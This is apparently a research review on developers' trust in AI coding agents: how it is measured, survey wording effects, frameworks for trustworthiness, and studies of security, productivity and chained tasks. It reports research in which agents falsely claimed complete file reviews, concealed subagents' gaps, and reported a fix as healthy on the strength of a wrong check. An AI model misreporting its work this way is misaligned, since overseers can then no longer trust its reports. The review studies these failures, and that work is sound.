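
Choudhuri and colleagues defined trust and measured it with an existing scale. According to Baltes and colleagues, this is unusual in software engineering research. They searched 2,670 full papers published between 2022 and 2024 in leading software engineering conferences and journals, and found 58 that mentioned trust in the title or abstract. Three of the 58 defined trust, and one used an established model of it, Lee and See's.

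For comparison, they examined papers from neighbouring fields. In information systems, which studies how organisations use technology, 20 of the 24 papers built on an existing model. They argue that software researchers who each use their own idea of trust can't combine their results or check a company's claim that its tool has "increased trust".

The count makes the research look slightly worse than it is. A paper can mention trust in its abstract without being about trust, and trust was a side issue in at least one of the 58. The search also missed studies published elsewhere, such as Cheng's study of online communities, which appeared in a journal on interactive systems, and Google's study of code completion, which appeared at a specialist AI conference. But Google's researchers also used acceptance as a stand-in for trust, so a wider search would not necessarily have made the research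 look better.

Baltes and colleagues use PICSE as an example of a framework that researchers built without a theory of trust. This matters for the questionnaire because PICSE lists influences on trust without separating them as the Mayer model does. That model distinguishes how trustworthy a party seems, how readily a person trusts in general, and how risky the situation is. Choudhuri and colleagues asked about willingness to take risks, but used it to predict intended use rather than trust. They did not measure how readily participants trust in general, so some of the differences they found may reflect trusting people giving high ratings to everything.

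Validated questionnaires exist for propensity to trust, willingness to be vulnerable, and perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Baltes and colleagues recommend combining such questionnaires with measures of behaviour, and show how each would fit into the Mayer model. They did not test the combination on developers, so it is unclear whether it would explain more than PICSE does.

Researchers who start from an established model may also miss factors that it leaves out. The Mayer model defines trust without regard to monitoring, but in interviews engineers repeatedly mentioned how easily they could check a tool's output. A questionnaire about ability, benevolence and integrity would not have covered this. Researchers could include ease of checking under perceived risk, since an error that is easy to catch does less harm, but they would first have to know that it matters. Interviews can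 show that it matters, and an established model can then help explain how it relates to trust.

### Acceptance and judgement

The main criticism is of treating accepted suggestions as a measure of trust, because acceptance is a behaviour that also depends on deadlines and the task. Baltes and colleagues add that a high acceptance rate would not show whether a developer's trust is based on good evidence, or how it differs between tasks.

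Developers with the same acceptance rate can differ widely in how many incorrect suggestions they accept. In an invented example, an assistant makes the same 100 suggestions to two developers, Nadia and Oscar, and 60 of the suggestions are correct. Each developer accepts 60 suggestions, but Nadia accepts 55 correct and 5 incorrect ones, while Oscar accepts 36 correct and 24 incorrect ones.

| | Nadia | Oscar |
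| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct suggestions accepted | 55 | 36 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 5 | 24 |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 5 | 24 |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 35 | 16 |
| Good decisions in total | 90 | 52 |

Nadia and Oscar both accept 60% of suggestions, which is also the share of suggestions that were correct. But Nadia accepts 92% of the correct suggestions and only 13% of the wrong ones. Oscar accepts 60% of each, so he would do just as well by accepting suggestions at random. As a result, 40% of the code he accepts is wrong, compared with 8% of hers.

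The table doesn't show how much either of them trusts the assistant. Both may think equally poorly of it, even if Nadia reads every line and Oscar has no time to read anything.

Acceptance can still be useful for comparing designs, as Baltes and colleagues concede. Suppose a company randomly gives half its developers a version of the assistant that explains its suggestions. Deadlines and difficult tasks should affect both halves about equally, so a clear difference in acceptance probably comes from the explanations. The company would know that the design had changed what developers did, but not whether the explanations had changed their trust or just saved them time.

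The acceptance rate doesn't show whether the change was an improvement. If a new version marks uncertain lines, Oscar might reject ten of the wrong suggestions he used to accept and leave his other decisions unchanged. His acceptance rate would fall from 60% to 50%, while his good decisions would rise from 52 to 62. A company that judged the new version by its acceptance rate would discard it. To avoid this mistake, researchers need to know which suggestions were correct, which is much harder to establish than which ones developers accepted.

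Acceptance can also influence trust. Wang and colleagues designed a dashboard that shows developers their acceptance rate for Copilot's suggestions, and found that it helped them adjust their expectations to what the tool could do. In the Mayer model, this rate is evidence about the tool's ability. Oscar's rate would be poor evidence because he accepts wrong suggestions as readily as correct ones.

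Questionnaires have their own weakness, which is that respondents risk nothing by agreeing with a statement about trust. Baltes and colleagues contrast this with leaving a child with a babysitter, which shows trust in a way that no rating can. Even that is imperfect evidence, because the parents may have had nobody else to ask.

### Trust laundering

Developers may also accept AI-generated code because they trust their team's tests, reviews and automated checks, rather than the AI itself. Baltes and colleagues call this *trust laundering*. They describe a developer who thinks "our tests will catch potential issues" and so accepts AI output despite having little trust in it.

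They think software development encourages it. Teams often reward developers for finishing tasks quickly, while the harm from a bad change may come months later and fall on a reviewer, a security team or a customer. The developer may have left the company by then. The risk can therefore seem small to the person who accepts the code, even though the organisation is as exposed as before.

This is an argument rather than a finding, and relying on checks is not always a mistake. Suppose a developer believes that 20% of an assistant's suggestions contain a fault and that her team's tests catch 90% of faults. She can accept every suggestion and expect only 2% of them to bring a fault into the product, which may be fine for an internal tool. If the tests actually catch only half the faults, the figure is 10%, and she has overestimated the tests even though she judged the assistant correctly.

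The chip designers Moss and colleagues interviewed relied on their checks in much the same way, but they also kept the AI's contributions small enough for those checks to work. "Laundering" seems a fair description only when developers rely on checks without knowing what the checks can catch.

Acceptance rates and survey answers may both reflect trust in the whole process rather than in the assistant alone. If the developer in the example moved to a project with few tests, she might start rejecting most suggestions, and a researcher looking only at the logs could conclude that she had lost trust in the assistant. Asking separately about the assistant and the checks would help avoid this mistake.

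### Did trust nearly triple in a year?

The most widely quoted figures on developers' trust come from Stack Overflow's annual survey. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that more than 87% of respondents had "some level of trust" in AI output and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before, although the two figures come from different questions.

In 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of output from AI tools. They could say that they trusted or distrusted it, somewhat or highly, or give a neutral answer. In 2026, it dropped the mention of accuracy and asked how far developers trusted what AI tools and agents, a new addition, produced in their work. The 14,304 people who answered this question chose one of six new options.

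| Answer in 2026 | Share |
| --- | --- |
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87% combines the four answers that begin "I trust it", three of which set a condition or limit. Only one answer expresses distrust, and it doesn't measure how strong that distrust is. The 2025 survey distinguished strong distrust from mild, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that 20% of the most experienced developers highly distrusted AI. The 2026 options can't show whether that group has grown or shrunk.

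A developer who checks all AI output because they think it is often wrong could have answered "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026, the same developer could honestly choose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and would count among the 87%.

The new answer options could account for the whole rise in reported trust, even if no developer changed their mind. *Stack Overflow Survey* (Waters, 2026) reports that 33% of developers trusted AI's accuracy in 2025 and 46% distrusted it, which leaves about 21% who did neither. In a group of 100 developers who answered in these proportions and kept the same views over the following year, the 33 who trusted AI would choose a new option that begins "I trust it". The 21 in the middle and 33 of the 46 who distrusted AI would also choose one if they trust it for at least low-risk or easily checked work, bringing the total to 87.

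The earlier figure of 31% is hard to trace. Waters reports that Stack Overflow has given the 2025 share as both 33% and 29%. According to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), 31% was the share of developers who *distrusted* AI's accuracy in 2024. The match may be a coincidence, but the comparison would be unsound with any of these numbers.

The survey's question about attitudes to AI tools provides a rough check. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 59.7% of respondents were positive and 20.4% negative in 2025, compared with 62.0% and 21.5% in 2026. Liking a tool is different from trusting it, and Stack Overflow seems to have reworded some of these answers too. Still, if trust had nearly tripled, attitudes would probably have changed more.

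Some real increase in trust is plausible, because the tools improved during the year and more people had used agents. Stack Overflow found that 31% of respondents used agents in 2025, and 59% did in a smaller survey in April 2026. But the growth in agent use also means that many people were thinking of a different kind of tool when they answered the trust question.

### Who answers, and what they can answer

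The survey's respondents also changed. More than 49,000 people responded in 2025. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports just over 30,000 responses in seven weeks. The share of respondents who were freelance or self-employed rose from 3.9% to 10.5%. Stack Overflow interprets this as a move towards independent work, but such a large jump in one year may partly reflect who chose to respond.

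Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that respondents to the Stack Overflow survey are not a random sample, since Stack Overflow promotes it mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who now ask an AI instead of visiting the site may be less likely to see the survey. Stack Overflow also dropped the question about whether respondents were developers by profession from the 2026 survey, which makes it harder to compare the same group across years.

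The mix of countries could also affect the results. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools somewhat or highly, compared with 22% in Germany. If more Indian and fewer German developers answered the next survey, average trust would rise even if no one changed their mind.

The answers a survey offers can make a large difference to measured trust, even within one year. *Survey Questions* shows that DORA, Google's research programme, asks developers how much they trust the quality of AI-generated code, with five answers from "not at all" to "a great deal". In 2025, 30% reported little or no trust, so about 70% trusted it at least "somewhat". That is more than twice the share who trusted AI's accuracy in Stack Overflow's survey that year. The two surveys had different samples and used different scales. DORA's scale has no neutral answer and no way to express active distrust, so a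 lukewarm developer would probably choose "somewhat" and count as trusting.

The new Stack Overflow question is also more informative than the old one because it asks when developers trust AI as well as whether they do. About 81% chose one of the three answers with a condition or limit, and only 6.6% trusted it with important decisions. The most common condition, being able to check the output easily, is the one that Choudhuri and colleagues dropped from their analysis.

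Stack Overflow says in its summary that the 48% of developers trust AI only for "low risk, easily verifiable tasks", but the answer they chose does not mention risk, and low-risk tasks had a separate answer. Many developers may hold both views but could choose only one answer, so the survey can't show how many care about being able to check AI output. The number is probably well above 48%.

Stack Overflow could keep the new question and still measure change by asking a random half of respondents the old one. The difference between the two halves would show how much the wording affects answers, and answers to the old wording could be compared with those from 2025, allowing for changes in who took part.

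## Frameworks for deciding whether a coding agent deserves trust

Measuring how much developers trust a coding agent doesn't show whether the agent deserves that trust. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tried to work out what would justify relying on an agent.

### From causes of trust to reasons for it

A developer may trust an agent with database migrations because a colleague recommended it. A record of 200 migrations that ran without losing data would help justify that trust. PICSE covers both kinds of influence without separating them, because the engineers were explaining what affected their trust rather than what should affect it.

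Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25 people, mostly students, researchers and engineers, for *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, and 60% struggled to tell trust from trustworthiness or saw no difference. Khati and colleagues also separate distrust from a lack of trust. A newcomer who has never used an agent merely lacks trust in it, while a developer who expects it to delete the wrong files distrusts it.

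They reviewed 18 papers on language models in software engineering and 70 on trust more generally, and recast the three qualities in the Mayer model for models that write code:

- *Ability* covers accuracy, efficiency and reliability.
- *Benevolence* means fitting the user's goals, both immediate ones, such as finishing a task, and long-term ones, such as keeping up programming skills.
- *Integrity* concerns how the makers built and trained the model, including security, privacy and bias in the data.

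Integrity changes the most. In the Mayer model, it depends partly on whether words match deeds. In this version, it mainly concerns how the AI model was developed, so one trained on carefully chosen data could score well on integrity even if it reported passing tests that it never ran.

*Agentic AI Software Engineers* (Roychoudhury, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), an opinion article, lists 14 factors in trust. The seven technical ones are correctness, security, performance, maintainability, compliance with good practice, testing, and safe dependencies (the outside code a program uses). The seven human ones are explainability, bias and ethics, familiarity, over-reliance, fit with the developer's expertise, collaboration, and team practice. This list also mixes reasons to trust code with causes of trust. Security is a reason to rely on code, but a familiar style can make code easier to accept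 whether or not it works. Over-reliance is a mistake the developer may make, not a quality of the code.

*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* builds on both lists and shares an author, Baishakhi Ray, with the second. It groups the qualities of a trustworthy agent into four dimensions. The questions in the table are about a hypothetical agent that writes code to delete inactive customer accounts.

| Dimension | What it covers | Example question |
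| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical quality | Correctness, reliability, performance, robustness, security, cost | Does the code delete the right accounts and no others? |
| Transparency and accountability | Explanations, traceable decisions, clear responsibility | Why did the agent choose 12 months as the limit, and who approved it? |
| Epistemic humility | Stating uncertainty and limitations | Did the agent mention that it didn't know how to treat accounts with unpaid invoices? |
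| Societal and ethical alignment | Fairness, privacy, legal compliance, safety, sustainability | Must the company keep any of these records by law? |

According to the paper, no single dimension guarantees that an agent is trustworthy, and an agent can be weak in one and still deserve trust. That is reasonable, but a team still needs to know which dimensions matter for a given job. For example, an agent that never expresses uncertainty may be fine for renaming variables in well-tested code but dangerous for deleting accounts.

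### Thompson's compiler

The framework in *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, published in November 2026, is an attempt to supply this missing step. It starts from an old problem in computer security. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described how to hide a secret way into a computer system so that nobody could find it by reading the source code. Ken Thompson was one of the creators of the Unix operating system, and the trick used its compiler, the program that translates source code into a *binary*, the instructions a computer runs. It takes three steps:

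1. Thompson adds code to the compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, the result also accepts a password that he knows. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this.
2. He adds a second piece of code so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both additions into the new compiler.
3. He compiles the altered source code once, installs the result as the official compiler, and deletes both additions from the source code.

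The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler restores the additions each time someone uses it to compile a new compiler. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Even a careful reading of the source code would not reveal the additions, because they are in the installed compiler.

Teams of agents create a similar dependence. One agent may write the requirements, another the design and a third the code. In the framework's main example, a developer approves a design by Claude Code, and GitHub Copilot then writes code to fit it. She never reads the design again, but she still relies on it through Copilot's code.

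The comparison is limited because Thompson's trick was deliberate and left no trace in the source code, whereas an agent's mistakes are usually accidental and often visible in the code. But a reader may not recognise a mistake that began earlier in the chain. If the design wrongly allows only one address per customer, code that stores one address will look correct.

In his PhD dissertation, David A. Wheeler later described a way to detect Thompson's trick. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the final binary differs from the suspect compiler's binary, something is wrong. Such an exact comparison doesn't work for agents, since two good agents will write different code for the same task. But the general idea of getting evidence from outside the chain under suspicion still applies.

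### Why, what and how much

The framework has three questions about a particular case of reliance. *Why trust?* covers who relies on whom. Its three *scenarios* are a developer relying on an agent, an agent relying on another agent, and an organisation or software system relying on agents' work.

*What trust?* classifies reliance by autonomy and persistence. In terms of autonomy, trust is *assistive* if a person keeps control over what takes effect, and *delegated* if the agent can change code, run tools or open pull requests itself. In terms of persistence, *process* trust concerns repeated rounds of writing, testing and revising, while *propagated* trust concerns output that outlives the exchange and that other work builds on.

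The paper treats each end of the two axes as a separate *configuration*, which gives four. Two axes would normally be combined, which would also give four categories, such as delegated and propagated together. Keeping the ends separate makes some cases hard to classify. For example, the paper labels an organisation's reliance on merged changes as delegated, although other people will also build on those changes. A team could avoid the problem by recording a position on both axes.

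*How much trust?* does not produce an amount, despite its name. It identifies which of five properties need evidence.

| Property | Meaning | Example of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional adequacy | The output does the job | The share of tests that pass after each revision |
| Contextual groundedness | The output fits the project and its constraints | Links from the code to the specification it follows |
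| Verifiability | People can check or explain the output | A way to trace a fault to the decision that caused it |
| Stability | The agent behaves consistently in similar conditions | The same test results over repeated runs |
| Failure impact | How severe failures are, and how easy to detect and undo | A way to reverse any change the agents merged |

Unlike the other four, failure impact depends heavily on the situation. The same faulty code does more harm in a payment system than in a prototype. In the Mayer model, failure impact would be part of the risk rather than a quality of the trusted party.

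The properties also affect one another. Code that works by itself may fail in a project whose conventions the agent misunderstood, so functional adequacy depends on contextual groundedness. Checking one run helps little if the next could differ, so the value of verification depends on stability.

### One patch, two sets of evidence

The paper illustrates the framework with a *patch*, a small change to existing code, that makes a failing test pass. For example, the test might belong to an online shop and fail because refunds on discounted orders are too high.

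In the first case, a developer reads the patch before accepting it. Functional adequacy and contextual groundedness matter most, since the patch has to be correct and fit the surrounding code. In the second, the agent commits the same patch without review. The patch still has to be correct, but failure impact matters most, because a subtle error may go unnoticed until the shop has paid out wrong refunds. Stability also becomes important, because the agent will make its next decision unsupervised too.

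The paper names these properties without specifying evidence for the patch, so the evidence in the table is an illustration.

| Property | A developer reads the patch | The agent commits it unread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional adequacy | The test passes, and she can see that the fix works for any discount | Tests the agent did not write cover many discounts, including 0% and 100% |
| Contextual groundedness | She recognises the project's own rounding function | An automatic check rejects any other way of rounding money |
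| Stability | Less urgent, because she will read the next patch too | The agent fixes the bug correctly in repeated runs, and its earlier patches have rarely needed reversing |
| Failure impact | She can reject the patch before it affects customers | An alarm detects refunds larger than the payment, and the team has practised undoing a change |

Invented figures can illustrate how much review can matter. Suppose 95% of the agent's patches are correct and the developer catches four out of five faulty ones. Then 1% of patches bring a fault into the shop, and the chance of at least one fault in 20 patches is about 18%. Without review, the chance with the same agent is about 64%.

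The framework assumes that a developer who reads a patch will catch its faults. The interviews on human oversight showed that developers often skim an agent's summary or rely on passing tests instead of reading the patch. A team may therefore classify its use of an agent as assistive when the work is delegated in practice. If the team doesn't know how many faults its reviews catch, it would be safer to ask for the evidence in the last column.

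Under the framework's proposal for longer chains, each agent would attach a record to its output. The record would list the configuration, the properties claimed, the evidence for them and anything the agent could not verify, such as the version of a dependency. This could stop the next agent from treating a guess as fact, but each agent would be reporting on its own work.

### Selected evidence and who selects it

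*Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* makes a broader proposal with the same weakness. Agents produce more code than people can read, and reading every step the agents took would take even longer. The paper therefore recommends *evidence-centric inspection*, in which developers examine selected evidence that the output can be relied on instead of reading all the output.

For the refund patch, a developer might see half a page showing the rule the agent followed, the tests that cover it, and a warning that the agent assumed the shop applies discounts before tax. She could check that assumption in a minute, but might have missed it if she had only read the code. The paper also proposes that AI agents keep checking how the code behaves after release. This could catch faults that the tests missed, though some customers may already have received the wrong refund.

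The proposal depends on showing developers the right evidence, but the paper does not settle who chooses it. In the paper, trustworthiness depends partly on what a system "chooses to reveal". If the agent selects the evidence, a single misunderstanding can affect both the code and the summary. For example, an agent that overlooked tax would not list its assumption about tax, and the developer would have no reason to suspect a gap. If the tool's vendor sets the selection rules, it has an interest in making the agent look reliable. A team can set its own rules, but it has to know in advance where faults are likely.

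Yang and colleagues also found that agents' accounts of their work are often wrong. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to evidence-centric inspection. They gave 12 models five tasks that required reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. They compared each report with the record of what the agent had read.

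In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a file counted as read if the agent saw a single distinctive line of it. All the files would have fitted within the model's memory limit. The agent falsely claimed that 52.8% of these incomplete reviews were complete, and it did not mention the gap in another 27.5%. It made 409 such false claims and completed only 366 reviews, so even if it had described every complete review as complete, its claims of completeness would have been true less than half the time.

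Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had looked at every file. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to pass work to subagents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the main agent hid the gap in its final report in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. This is a problem for the framework's agent-to-agent scenario, since the main agent may also conceal what its subagents failed to do.

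Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, and their rates would not apply to all work. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favourable, finding that agents' descriptions of their pull requests generally match the edits. On one measure of similarity in meaning, agents' descriptions averaged 0.94 and people's averaged 0.93. But a description can closely resemble the code and still be false. "Corrects refunds on discounted orders" matches the subject of the refund patch whether or not the patch works.

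Baishakhi Ray, who co-wrote the proposal for evidence-centric inspection, has raised this problem too. In *Agentic AI SE*, the slides for a June 2026 talk, Ray and Roychoudhury (2026) point out that users mainly deal with agents' explanations of what the agents claim to have done, and ask whether those explanations are sufficient and trustworthy.

Developers can reduce the problem by using evidence the agent did not write. Software around the agent can record which files it opened and which commands it ran, which is how Smyth and colleagues caught the false claims. Even genuine records can mislead if they concern the wrong thing. In one case Yang and colleagues studied, an agent reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check had tested the previous version.

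Mathematical proof offers stronger evidence. Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues envision tools that turn a user's requirements into a formal specification, write code and prove that it meets the specification. A separate program can check the proof, so nobody has to rely on the agent's claim. But the proof only shows that the code meets the specification. If the specification wrongly applies discounts before tax, the refunds will always be wrong even though the proof is valid. A person would still have to check the specification, though it may be much shorter than the code.

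### Comparison with PICSE

The frameworks differ from PICSE in their purpose and in the evidence behind them.

| Framework | Whose viewpoint | What it analyses | How its creators derived it | Tests so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PICSE | Engineers who use tools | Factors that influence trust | Interviews with 18 engineers | A survey of 238 developers did not support its five categories |
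| Khati and colleagues | Researchers, with some input from practitioners | Definitions, causes and measures of trust in coding models | Reviews of 88 papers and a survey of 25 people | None of the framework as a whole |
| Roychoudhury and colleagues | Researchers | Technical and human factors in trusting AI-written code | Expert opinion | None |
| *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* | Researchers | Qualities of an agent and how to inspect them | Earlier literature and argument | None |
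| *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* | Whoever relies on the agent: a developer, another agent or an organisation | One case of reliance and the evidence it needs | Earlier theories and argument | None, only an illustrative workflow |

The frameworks for agents are conceptual. No study has validated them, and they contain no data on whether teams that use them make better decisions. PICSE has more evidence behind it as an account of what influences engineers, but that evidence can't show which factors *should* influence them.

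Frameworks that begin with researchers' ideas can also omit things that matter to users. The chip designers in an earlier study cared less about accuracy than about how much trouble a tool caused. An agent could satisfy all five properties in the November framework and still be too much trouble to use. That framework also deliberately leaves out bias and ethics, on the grounds that they concern an agent's general conduct rather than a particular case of reliance. But bias can matter in a particular case, such as when a bank relies on an agent to write code for screening loan applications.

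The framework's creators suggest comparing its results with how much developers actually trust an agent. Developers may trust an agent too much or too little, so agreement with them would not show that the framework is right. Researchers could test it better by giving some teams the framework and others an ordinary checklist, asking both to assess changes already known to be faulty or sound, and counting how many faulty changes each group approves and how many sound ones it rejects.

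Researchers could start more simply by asking several engineers to classify the same workflow separately. If one called the refund patch "delegated" and another called it "propagated", the two engineers would ask for different evidence about the same three lines of code.

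## Whether trust matches reliability, and designs meant to improve the match

To tell whether developers' trust is calibrated, researchers have to find out what developers believe and then test whether the belief is true. Few studies have done both. Most of those concern security or speed, because researchers can search code for known weaknesses and time how long a task takes.

### Secure code and confidence in it

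In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 students and professionals security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant ran on an OpenAI model from 2022, so the result is weak evidence of how secure today's AI-written code is.

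Other early experiments found less harm. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who wrote C code with an AI model introduced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one. In another study, people using GitHub Copilot wrote more secure code than others on harder problems and did about as well on easier ones.

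Jost and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 159 developers hired through the freelancing site Upwork. Each had to build the main functions of a small website where users register, log in, and add or delete links. The researchers instructed everyone to pay attention to security. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Two researchers scored each working program from 0 to 5, giving one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. The developers rated their own program's security and their trust in Gemini, apparently on the same seven-point scale.

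| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working programs, out of 53 | 47 | 41 | 50 |
| Security score, out of 5 | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Developers' own rating of security | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Trust in Gemini in general | – | 4.85 | 4.76 |
| Trust in Gemini to write secure code | – | 4.20 | 4.06 |

The differences in security scores were not statistically significant, although paid Gemini's advantage over no AI came close. In all three groups, developers thought their programs were fairly secure, but the programs avoided only about two of the five weaknesses. This looks like overconfidence, though Gemini doesn't seem to have caused it, because developers without AI rated their work almost as highly.

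About 95% of the working programs in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Only four participants mentioned doing anything to prevent it, and many may not have known what to look for. Gemini seemed to help more with password storage, a familiar problem. About 19% of programs written with it stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those written without AI. A developer with well-calibrated trust would therefore rely on Gemini more for storing passwords than for preventing forged requests.

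The comparison probably makes the free version look a little better than it is, because it leaves out 21 programs that did not work, 12 of them from the free-Gemini group.

Developers' reasons for trusting or distrusting Gemini show why a trust score is hard to interpret. Forty-one said they trusted its suggestions because they could check them, while 24 gave distrust as their reason for checking. One developer trusted the code because they didn't know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure. Another reasoned that "it is their paid version, so it must generate good code, right?" Overall, though, developers trusted the paid version about as much as the other one.

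### Caution that does not reach the prompt

Developers can also show security awareness when they talk about their work but not when they program. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional engineers first described how they handle security, and 14 of them then programmed with Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. They could add a feature, start a new project or fix a bug. The task descriptions did not mention security, but each task had a security problem that a careful engineer might notice.

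In the interviews, most engineers said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Several compared the AI to a junior colleague whose work needs checking. Yet at least 12 of the 14 engineers (all 14, according to one passage in the paper) left security out of their first prompt. Only two caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned.

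One of them was adding a feature that let users edit their profiles. She noticed that the agent's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by entering a different ID. Once his code worked, the other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained. The agent answered that an attacker could overload the server, which he admitted he had not thought of.

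These engineers' stated trust may have been about right, but it had little effect on how they relied on the tools. One participant gave a possible reason: "I become lazy with AI tools." However, nobody in the study worked without AI, so the study can't show that AI made anyone less careful. The stakes were also low. One engineer was satisfied with his result but said he would not have been in his actual job. But everyone had just spent part of an hour discussing security, which should have made them more alert to it than usual.

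Confidence can also be a poor guide to how thoroughly people check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 written accounts by researchers who program, most of them at US universities. Each account covered one task the researcher had done with AI, how they had decided whether the result was acceptable, and how confident they were in their ability to evaluate it. Just over half described running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% review by another person.

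O'Brien and colleagues found that researchers who described more thorough checks were not reliably more confident in their evaluation. Their confidence was more closely related to their belief in the tool and in their own ability to do the task alone. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones did the opposite. The team did not see the code, so they can't say whose confidence was justified. Respondents may also have left out checks that seemed too routine to mention.

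### Feeling faster

In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether developers can tell how much time AI saves them. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7.

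The developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI. Specialists asked to forecast the result were further off, with those in economics predicting a saving of 39% and those in machine learning 38%.

The developers interviewed by Wang and colleagues counted time saved among the main practical benefits that made a tool worth trusting, although a developer can trust an assistant's code to be correct while knowing that it slows them down. In the trial, developers' estimate of the time saved had barely changed after they finished the work themselves, which shows that direct experience does not necessarily correct a mistaken belief about speed. One possible reason is that waiting for AI and correcting it feels less tiring than writing code, though the trial did not establish this.

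The slowdown finding is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. In February, METR (2026) reported that returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new developers took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks for which AI was likely to help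 most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put others off.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question's wording. The difference may arise because people do more low-value tasks when AI makes those tasks quick, such as building a dashboard that nobody needs.

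METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The researchers examined seven people who, on two questions, claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. They could see the published work of two of the seven and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

In July, METR (2026) tried a third approach, starting from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Standard economic models applied to this increase imply that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line of code was as good as before. A sceptic would question that assumption about quality.

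AI probably saves many developers time now. But as of its May report on the survey, METR knew of only one study that had compared developers' estimates with measured results for the same people, its own first trial. Nobody has shown that developers have become better at judging how AI affects their speed.

### One request and twenty requests

Developers can also misjudge an agent by relying on accurate evidence about a different kind of work. Suppose a developer has given an agent single requests for months and found that it gets 95% of them right. She then gives it 20 connected requests and leaves it to work unattended over the weekend.

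Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested this situation. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests each. Agents using ten models worked through each chain, starting a new conversation for every request and building on the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the work after each request, but the agents never learned the results.

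On average, the agents completed 95% of requests when given one at a time, but everything worked at the end of only 51% of the chains. In 39% of attempts, an agent got through all 20 requests without missing one or breaking something that had worked.

Much of this drop occurs because each additional request is another chance to fail. An agent with a 95% chance of completing each request has only about a 36% chance of completing 20 in a row, if the requests are independent. The developer in the example would overtrust her agent even though her estimate for single requests was right.

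Earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from working code. Some of these requests were harder anyway, but agents failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when they attempted the same requests starting from the human developers' code. Who had written the code mattered much less, since agents built on their own code almost as successfully as on human code once tests had confirmed that it worked.

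Having one agent review another's work would not have solved the problem. When Cuadron and Gupta asked the models whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Some accepted most of the wrong code, and others rejected about half of the correct code.

A person who tries the result can help without knowing what went wrong. When agents were told only that their work had failed and got one chance to repair it, they completed 59% of chains instead of 51%. Mistakenly rejecting one correct piece of work in ten reduced completion by at most two percentage points. But the repairs took dozens or even hundreds of extra model calls per chain, and something that had worked broke in a few more chains. The person also has to try each feature before giving the agent the next request.

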